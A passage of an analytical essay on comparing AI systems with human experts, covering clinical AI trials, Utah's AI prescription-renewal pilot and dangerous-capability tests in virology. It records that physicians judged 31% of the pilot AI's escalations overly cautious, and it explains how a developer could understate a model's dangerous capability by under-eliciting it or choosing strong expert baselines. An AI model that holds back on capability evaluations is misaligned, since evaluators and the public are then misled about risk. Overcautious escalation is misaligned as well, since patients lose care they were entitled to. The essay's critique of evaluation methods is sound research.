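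Scores depended on listing plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next steps, as well as on the final diagnosis, so the gap between 76% and 92% doesn't mean that physicians rejected a correct diagnosis in 16% of cases. A missing item scored zero, which favors a model that writes complete lists over a doctor who has an hour and leaves out the obvious. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave to GPT-4, while the physicians used their own, and eight of the 50 had never used such a tool. Goh and colleagues did not test which of these factors mattered most. The result shows that access to GPT-4 was not enough for these physicians, but it doesn't rule out that some physicians could benefit from it.

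Later trials were more encouraging. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, although they took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two workflows designed for collaboration. Doctors scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. Neither workflow was distinguishable from AI alone. The doctors may have nearly caught up with the AI, or the trial may have been too small to show how far behind they were.

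The better workflow may explain why doctors gained seven to ten points in Everett's trial and two in Goh's first trial, but the trials also used different tools and doctors. Bokov and colleagues cite two 2026 reviews that found clinicians with language models do better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely, and studies with disappointing results may be less likely to be published. Overall, the evidence suggests that language models can help doctors diagnose written cases. The evidence that doctors add anything to the models' accuracy on such cases is much weaker, which is one reason some people now argue for taking doctors out of certain decisions.

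Members of the public may gain even less than doctors. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they preferred. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. The chatbots alone were right about where to seek care in 56.3% of cases, and their users were right in less than 44.2%.

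The users had the full scenario, but the chatbot received only what they typed, and many left out important details. Even when a chatbot mentioned the right condition, users did not always choose it from the possibilities. Testing the model on a complete case summary misses both problems. The chatbots in the study are now old, and a newer one might prompt users with better questions, but a developer would have to test that with real users. The relevant measure for an app that advises the public is how many users end up with the right plan.

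These findings are compatible with the evidence that doctors and models make partly different mistakes. Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine independent diagnoses from doctors and models, whereas in most of the experiments here, one person read the AI's advice and decided how to use it.

### Warnings, first judgments and other remedies

A remedy for automation bias should help people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice too. Simply reducing reliance on AI may make matters worse. Rosbach and colleagues describe a measure of reliance called the weight of advice:

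weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells are cancerous, then settles on 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%, the weight of advice is 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the pathologist and its errors are independent. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The experts in Rosbach's study weighted the AI's estimate nearly as heavily as their own, and AI support generally improved their performance. The weight of advice therefore can't show on its own whether people rely on a system too much.

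Warnings about AI errors can reduce how much people follow bad advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants imagined that they were clinicians and sorted invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave systematically wrong advice on some samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a second experiment.

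In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group that worked without AI. People with the AI made more errors than this group, even after reading the warning. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so the AI could help little and the experiment is weak evidence of its overall value. But it shows that a warning may not undo the harm, even when people could see the right answer themselves. Some participants also kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it, but the warnings reduced this.

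According to earlier studies that Vicente and Matute cite, people can become less inclined to follow a system if they see it fail early. Dratsch and colleagues instead began with ten correct suggestions. A hospital could show new users some of the system's real mistakes during training, although this might also make them too reluctant to use it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 94 radiographers and students looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of the arm and hand. They first answered alone, which should have given them something to compare with the AI's answer. They then saw a heat map of the areas the AI had relied on, and later its diagnosis and confidence. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and it did not help students with X-rays that showed a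 problem.

The AI in this experiment was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Nine of the 21 showed a problem, so a system that declared every examination normal would also have been right on 12. Participants could not reliably reject advice from a system this weak, even after making a first judgment. Everett's trial also gives no sign that a first judgment improves accuracy, since doctors scored 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI did. But recording the first answer lets a hospital count how often the AI corrects or misleads its doctors, which it can't do from final decisions alone.

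In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled analysis, explanations made no significant difference to team performance, according to Vicente and Matute. Bokov and colleagues cite another study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis, although the explanations themselves contained errors. A useful explanation would have to be less convincing when the diagnosis was wrong, but a fluent model can write a good argument for a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one.

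Qazi's doctors made more mistakes when given flawed advice, despite their 20-hour training course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons, showing them the probability of each output, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The probabilities would help only if they fell when the system was likely to be wrong, but the confidence scores of the models in the dermatology comparison were almost the same on easy and hard cases.

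A remedy that works in a quiet experiment may fail on a busy ward. In Rosbach's study, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct estimates for wrong AI advice more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. The experts also relied more on the AI when short of time, and those with more experience relied on it less. Researchers therefore need to test remedies at normal working speed and with the least experienced people who will use the system.

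The lung trial shows how precise a remedy must be when an AI system is usually right. Suppose a warning led the pathologists to correct twice as many wrong AI answers, 52 instead of 26. If it also made them reject 26 more of the 5,144 right answers, or about one in 200, the total number of errors would not change. The warning might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were more dangerous than the ones it caused.

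## Clinical trials and live deployments

In most experiments on people working with AI, nobody's treatment depends on the answers. A trial or live deployment can record what happens to patients, such as whether a cancer appears after a clear scan or a drug puts someone in hospital. Measuring these outcomes usually takes thousands of patients and sometimes years, so many deployments instead record how often a doctor agrees with the system. Agreement can't reveal harm when the doctor makes the same mistake as the system.

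### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in a breast screening programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which a commercial system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest. Radiologists could see the system's output and decided which women to recall.

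The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *The Lancet*.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
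| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The investigators had decided to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher than under standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior by a narrow margin. That interval corresponds to between six fewer and three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. AI-supported reading also cut the number of readings by 44%.

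An interval cancer is usually found through symptoms, regardless of how the radiologist and the AI read the original mammogram. A tumour that both missed would therefore have counted against AI-supported reading, whereas in a study of agreement it would have counted as a success.

The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have caused symptoms later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The follow-up of about two years is too short to distinguish the two groups, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

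MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening service, so the investigators did not have to show that the software was as good as a radiologist. The result supports using this system with one or two radiologists in a programme like Sweden's, but it is weak evidence for letting the software read mammograms without a radiologist.

### Fewer errors on paper

In primary care, most patients recover or stay stable whatever the clinician does, so differences in outcome are harder to detect. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool used a language model to check clinicians' notes during the visit and warn them about possible errors. The study covered 39,849 visits, some with clinicians who had the tool and some with clinicians who did not.

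Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Care may have improved, but the patients' reports may have been too crude to show it. If only a few per cent of patients fail to recover, even a useful reduction in errors will barely change that figure. Part of the improvement may also have been in the records. The tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes may mark a question as missing when the clinician asked it but didn't write down the answer. The tool ran on an OpenAI model, and some of the study's authors worked for OpenAI. The reduction in errors is encouraging, but doctors judged those errors from records, and the study did not show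 that patients benefited.

### A baseline that may move

Even a sound trial compares a system with clinicians as they were at the time. If working with AI then changes clinicians, the original baseline may no longer describe them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

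| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was available | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the AI to point out adenomas and searched less carefully without it.

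The study was observational, though, and there are other possible explanations. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of equal length, so the doctors may have been busier and examined each patient more quickly. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been before AI was introduced, which suggests that something may have affected all the later examinations. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could easily have become less attentive. Data from similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

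Whatever the cause, whether the AI appears to help depends on the baseline. The adenoma detection rate in AI-assisted examinations was 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before the AI was introduced. A hospital that only compares current results with and without AI could report a benefit while detection gets worse overall. If the software failed, it would also have to rely on doctors who had become worse at finding adenomas unaided.

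### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. The test mainly checks whether physicians agree with the system. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field consents. For Doctronic, it relaxed the rule that only a licensed professional may authorise a renewal. The parties signed the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

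A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
3. The system asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests.
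4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs and blood thinners.

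Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, sets the aim of "clinical equivalency" with traditional care and describes three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

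The agreement lists measures to track, including how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves requests, and how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. The agreement sets no equivalence margin and no numerical threshold that the pilot must meet on any of these measures to advance.

For some measures, it isn't clear whether a higher or lower value is better. A high approval rate could mean that most requests were routine or that the system was careless. A fall in requests for a physician could mean that patients had fewer problems or had stopped noticing them.

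The evidence Doctronic offered in advance also concerned a different task. Its proposal cites the company's comparison of its system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care encounters, in which the system diagnosed new complaints. Renewing a blood-pressure drug depends more on what has changed since the last prescription, such as kidney function, than on diagnosis.

### What happens in phase two

Published accounts differ on how many cases will be reviewed in phase two of Doctronic's Utah pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. Under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision for 1,000 patients in that phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) likewise describes clinician review soon after each prescription in phase two, with random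 sampling only in phase three.

The state has since changed the contract, but the changes listed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* do not include reviewing a smaller share of cases. The evidence better supports full review than Fierce Healthcare's 10% figure. That figure matches the upper end of the phase-three sample, so Fierce Healthcare probably confused the two phases.

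If 10 of the 1,000 renewals in phase two were unsafe and reviewers recognised every unsafe renewal they saw, full review would find all 10. A 10% sample would find one on average, and none about a third of the time. Even full review would come too late to prevent some harm, because patients could already have taken the drug.

The state has also changed the rule for leaving phase one. Officials say the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, although the agreement refers to 250 patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions would cover fewer than 250 patients. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the state's approval.

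This is an improvement because if blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the first 250 prescriptions would include only about five of them, and the system could have started issuing blood thinners based on its record with allergy tablets. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if each class counts as a group, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before every class leaves phase one. But 250 cases per group is too few to rule out rare harms, and the change does not specify how many of the 250 the system must get right.

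### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

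The next table combines these percentages into counts per 100 requests. It assumes that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

| AI's decision | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Escalate | 8.7 | 19.3 |

Overall, the AI and the first physician agreed on about 85% of requests (kappa 0.61), whereas a system that approved everything would have agreed with the physician on 74%. The first physician thought that about 26 requests in every 100 needed more attention, and the AI recommended renewing 6.5 of those. By that physician's standard, it missed a quarter of the requests that should have gone to a person. This is hard to see from the 91% figure, which covers only the renewals the AI recommended.

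Those 6.5 requests were not necessarily dangerous, because a physician might have wanted a routine blood test that would have come back normal and that another physician might not have asked for. Officials therefore had a second physician review the cases in which the first wanted more information. Either the first or the second physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

The second physician therefore accepted about six of every nine disputed renewals. Re-reviewing only the disputed cases could raise the system's score but could not lower it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and also questioned 9% of them, including the three in every 100 that both physicians questioned. The other six in every 100 would be renewals the first physician had accepted, so both physicians would have approved only 85%. The same AI decisions could thus be reported as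 85%, 91% or 97% acceptable, depending on whether a renewal needed approval from both physicians, the first physician, or either one.

In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah state officials say physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, and the claim would fit the example above, in which the two physicians agree on 88% of the recommended renewals. But to measure agreement between physicians fairly, a second physician would also have to review some of the renewals that the first accepted. The published description mentions second reviews only of disputed renewals.

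The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which benefits when they agree with its system, though they may have been conscientious. They saw the system's recommendation before giving their own view, so automation bias may have influenced them. A physician who assessed each request without seeing the AI's decision would provide a better baseline, especially if someone other than Doctronic paid for the work.

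Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of requests. If there were 250, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around 91% agreement would run from about 86% to 94%. With 100 requests, it would run from 82% to 96%. These intervals would be wider if many requests came from the same patients or a few physicians did most of the reviews.

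Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, since the physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. This would save some patients a delay, but the system would probably also approve more requests that need a physician, unless it got better at identifying them. According to TechTarget, the state welcomes the caution for now. If Doctronic adjusts the threshold, the five-month figures will no longer describe the system in use.

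### What agreement leaves unmeasured

A physician reviewing a renewal judges it from the information the AI gathered. If the patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis and it does not appear in the dispensing record, the AI and the physician will probably both approve the renewal, and this will count as agreement in the pilot.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this gap. It lists what a full medical record may contain and a dispensing record lacks, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, reactions to drugs and notes from recent hospital stays. For example, a patient taking an antidepressant may since have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky. A patient taking metformin for diabetes may have developed kidney disease.

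Officials defend the pilot by arguing that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. Doctors covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing history alone. But the officials concede that this comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. They also acknowledge that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

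They considered requiring Doctronic either to obtain each patient's medical record or to arrange a free video appointment. They rejected the idea because it might exclude people without a regular doctor, who could be among those who would benefit most. Instead, they recommended that Doctronic offer both options by the second visit and record why any patient declines.

The same memorandum casts doubt on part of their reasoning, which was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. It gives metformin, which is on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. It also proposes that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill, and that Doctronic have current laboratory results before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. If these precautions are necessary,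 the original list included drugs that could not be renewed safely using only a questionnaire and a dispensing record.

The memorandum also proposes asking patients about bleeding before every renewal of a blood thinner and referring any positive answer to a physician. For these drugs, it recommends a physician visit at about 90 days, then reviews twice a year. The state later removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines. These changes came from people examining how particular drugs can harm patients, which overall agreement rates had not revealed.

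Agreement with physicians also does not measure what happened after patients took the drugs. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with the physicians as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but officials thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

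This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on someone recognising and reporting the harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes it learns about, but the agreement does not require it to contact every patient a few weeks later and ask about falls, bleeding or hospital visits. A patient who faints because a blood-pressure drug has become too strong may go to an emergency department whose staff have never heard of the pilot.

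Outcome data are also needed to show whether the service helps people. The policy memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. If the system helps patients avoid gaps in treatment, it could be worth using even if it makes slightly more errors than physicians. But officials wrote that they did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because they had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The state could therefore end advance review by physicians before it knows whether the service improves health.

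A trial could measure both harm and benefit by randomly assigning patients who need a renewal to Doctronic or to their usual route. Suppose 1% of patients in usual care have a drug-related emergency visit within 90 days, and the investigators want to rule out a rate of 2% or more with the AI. If the true rates are the same, they would need about 1,550 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling it out. Each group would be not much larger than the 1,250 patients planned for the first two phases. The investigators could also compare how many days patients went without their medicine, which the reviewing physicians' verdicts cannot show.

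### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members said they had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill involves a clinical decision, because someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

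The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, who runs the licensing division, and Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill before it reached a pharmacy. They said medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it failed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals.

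Their reply reasonably answers the demand for immediate suspension, since a physician's review should prevent many errors. It is less convincing against the objection itself, which also applies after advance review ends. The promise to act on failed benchmarks is hard to rely on because the agreement doesn't define failure. If the state's account of refill queues is right, physicians don't always do the careful reassessment that the board describes at every refill. Neither side had measured how often physicians renewing prescriptions in Utah make mistakes, so neither could show whether the system would do better or worse than current care.

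Other doctors raised similar concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. TechTarget reports that he wants common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise. It also quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford warning about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved system and those changes receive less scrutiny than the original did.

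The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, and the state has started an independent review of the reported data. The five-month results came before that review, so outside experts have not confirmed them. A reviewer could check whether Doctronic counted the decisions correctly. To judge whether the decisions were right, the reviewer would also need medical records or follow-up information that the AI and Doctronic's physicians did not have.

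### The October 2026 expansion

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced further pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The three new pilots cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). They could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

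Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI assesses a new patient and chooses a treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company a 12-month term that starts when the service opens. The system can prescribe only certain creams and gels for adults, and it must block or escalate severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Choosing the wrong acne cream is also less likely to cause serious harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

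The state has set more precise conditions for these treatment pilots than for Doctronic's. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To move past that stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI over hundreds of cases, and the system must not miss any case that its safety rules should have stopped. Later, physicians will check at least 10% of cases each month. Any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the pilot to full physician review.

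A numerical threshold makes it possible to fail, but the result still depends on how officials calculate agreement. Agreement with Doctronic's recommended renewals was 91% if only the first physician's opinion counted, which would miss a 95% threshold, and 97% if approval by either physician was enough, which would pass. The result also depends on chance. If physicians agreed with the AI in exactly 95% of 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 97%. The separate rule about missed safety stops may protect patients better than the 95% threshold, because hundreds of harmless prescriptions can't offset one dangerous one, but it covers only the dangers that the people who wrote the rules thought of.

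## Expert baselines in tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers also compare their models with experts when testing whether the models could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Matching the experts in these tests is a warning sign, whereas in medicine it makes a system a candidate for release. A baseline that understates expert performance can therefore make a medical system seem readier for release than it is, but make a model in these tests seem more dangerous than it is.

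Suppose virologists would normally score 60% on a test, but the researchers happen to recruit weaker ones who score 45%. A model that scores 50% will appear to beat the experts, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If researchers compared a diagnostic system with a similarly weak sample of doctors, the developer might release a system that is worse than most doctors.

| Fault in the comparison | Test of a medical system | Test for a dangerous capability |
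|---|---|---|
| Experts score lower than their colleagues would | Premature release | False alarm |
| Experts score higher than their colleagues would | Needless delay | Missed danger |
| Model scores lower than it could | Needless delay | Missed danger |

A developer eager to release a model would benefit from comparing it with weak experts in the medical test but with strong experts in the test for dangerous capabilities. In the second test, it would also benefit from not trying hard to get the model's best performance. False alarms also do harm, because safeguards against weapons can block legitimate biologists. But a missed danger could do far more harm, so it makes sense to accept some false alarms.

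Expert baselines can differ on the same test. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists two groups of PhD-level experts who took GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One group scored 81% and the other 70%. A model that scored 75% would have set off an alarm only if it were compared with the second group.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

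The best-known expert baseline in this field comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments. It covers methods that could be misused but leaves out overtly hazardous material. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it, the test has 322 questions, many with images.

Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. The virologists could use the internet and answered questions in their own sub-areas. In these respects, the baseline is stronger than the one in Microsoft's first study, where generalists worked from memory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, gives a similar expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images. The report lists 279 questions in the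 full test, so it may have used a different version.

The scoring partly explains why experts did so badly. Each question can have several correct answers, and a person must select all of them to score. If an expert had an independent 74% chance of judging each of a question's five statements correctly, they would get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵).

Models now score much higher. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. In the same example, that would mean judging about 88% of the statements correctly. The model's score is more than twice the experts', but its accuracy on individual statements could be 14 percentage points higher than theirs. It would still make fewer than half as many errors as the experts.

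SecureBio also says GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who took the test. *AI and biological risk* reports that an earlier model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own sub-areas. These comparisons are less precise than they look, because many experts answered only some of the questions. An expert who would average 22% over many questions could easily score anywhere from 5% to 40% on 20 questions. On another SecureBio test, with 96 questions about very specialised biology, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

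### What a high score implies

Ho and Berg argue that low scores on such tests are more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to help anyone much in a laboratory, while one that answers them well might help, though other obstacles could still stop the person using it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise says the VCT measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out a biological attack.

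Sceptics point to two obstacles in particular: hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think some people overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. Ho and Berg still see the VCT as better evidence than most biology benchmarks, because its questions draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. But a written test cannot show whether someone could do the laboratory work.

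How much a model helps also depends on who is asking the questions. Experts wrote the VCT's questions, so each one already contains the relevant details in the right technical terms. A beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Members of the public had similar trouble using chatbots for medical advice in the British experiment.

### Beginners in a laboratory

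In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models help beginners. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted laboratory tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their results did not know which group they were in.

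Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The models available at the start of the study included OpenAI's o3, which had already matched top virologists on the VCT. A model can therefore do as well as experts on a written test without making a large difference to how beginners perform in a laboratory.

However, the trial doesn't show that the models gave no help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

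To rule out a danger, investigators need a version of the non-inferiority test in which the margin is the most help from AI that they will tolerate. For example, if 6.6% of people would succeed with or without AI, investigators would need about 220 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. That is nearly three times as many as in this trial.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence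 than a planned one, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Forty per cent of those with access to AI never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging what they could see. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have been enough.

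The trial ended in August 2025, and its main models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, are now several generations old. Anthropic released its latest models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), more than 14 months later. The public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, whereas the models in the trial had no safety filters. Today's models are more capable, but a member of the public may get less help from them on dangerous subjects. The trial can't show whether the greater capability or the stronger safeguards matter more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

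### Why these trials are hard to run

Researchers call a trial like this a human uplift study, because it measures how much access to AI improves people's performance. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the difficulties described by 16 people who had run or were running such studies.

Researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists for these tests, so they use students or professionals with different motives. The participants in Hong's trial received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A determined attacker might persist longer and learn to use the models better. One interviewee thought that someone new to AI might gain little from it at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it.

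The models also change during the studies. A cybersecurity researcher noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. If this happens halfway through a trial, the result mixes the performance of two systems. Participants in Hong's study also got new models partway through, including GPT-5. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixed versions available to researchers for the length of a study.

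People in the control group can easily open a chatbot, which would make AI look less helpful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasionally using AI for the study. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

Readers may be unable to check for these problems, because developers often publish few details. "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" one interviewee asked. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Security can justify withholding the tasks, but Ho and Berg point out that developers also omit harmless details. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement in planning scores would signal significant additional risk. The baseline was 25%, so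 the model would have had to raise people's scores to 125%. Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

Even a well-run study measures only how much people gain from a model now, on the tasks the researchers chose, but developers need to know how much people might gain over the next few years, including by routes that nobody tested.

### What experts predicted

Developers who lack trial results often ask experts what a model could do. The Forecasting Research Institute checked two sets of such predictions and found that one overestimated what models could do and the other underestimated it.

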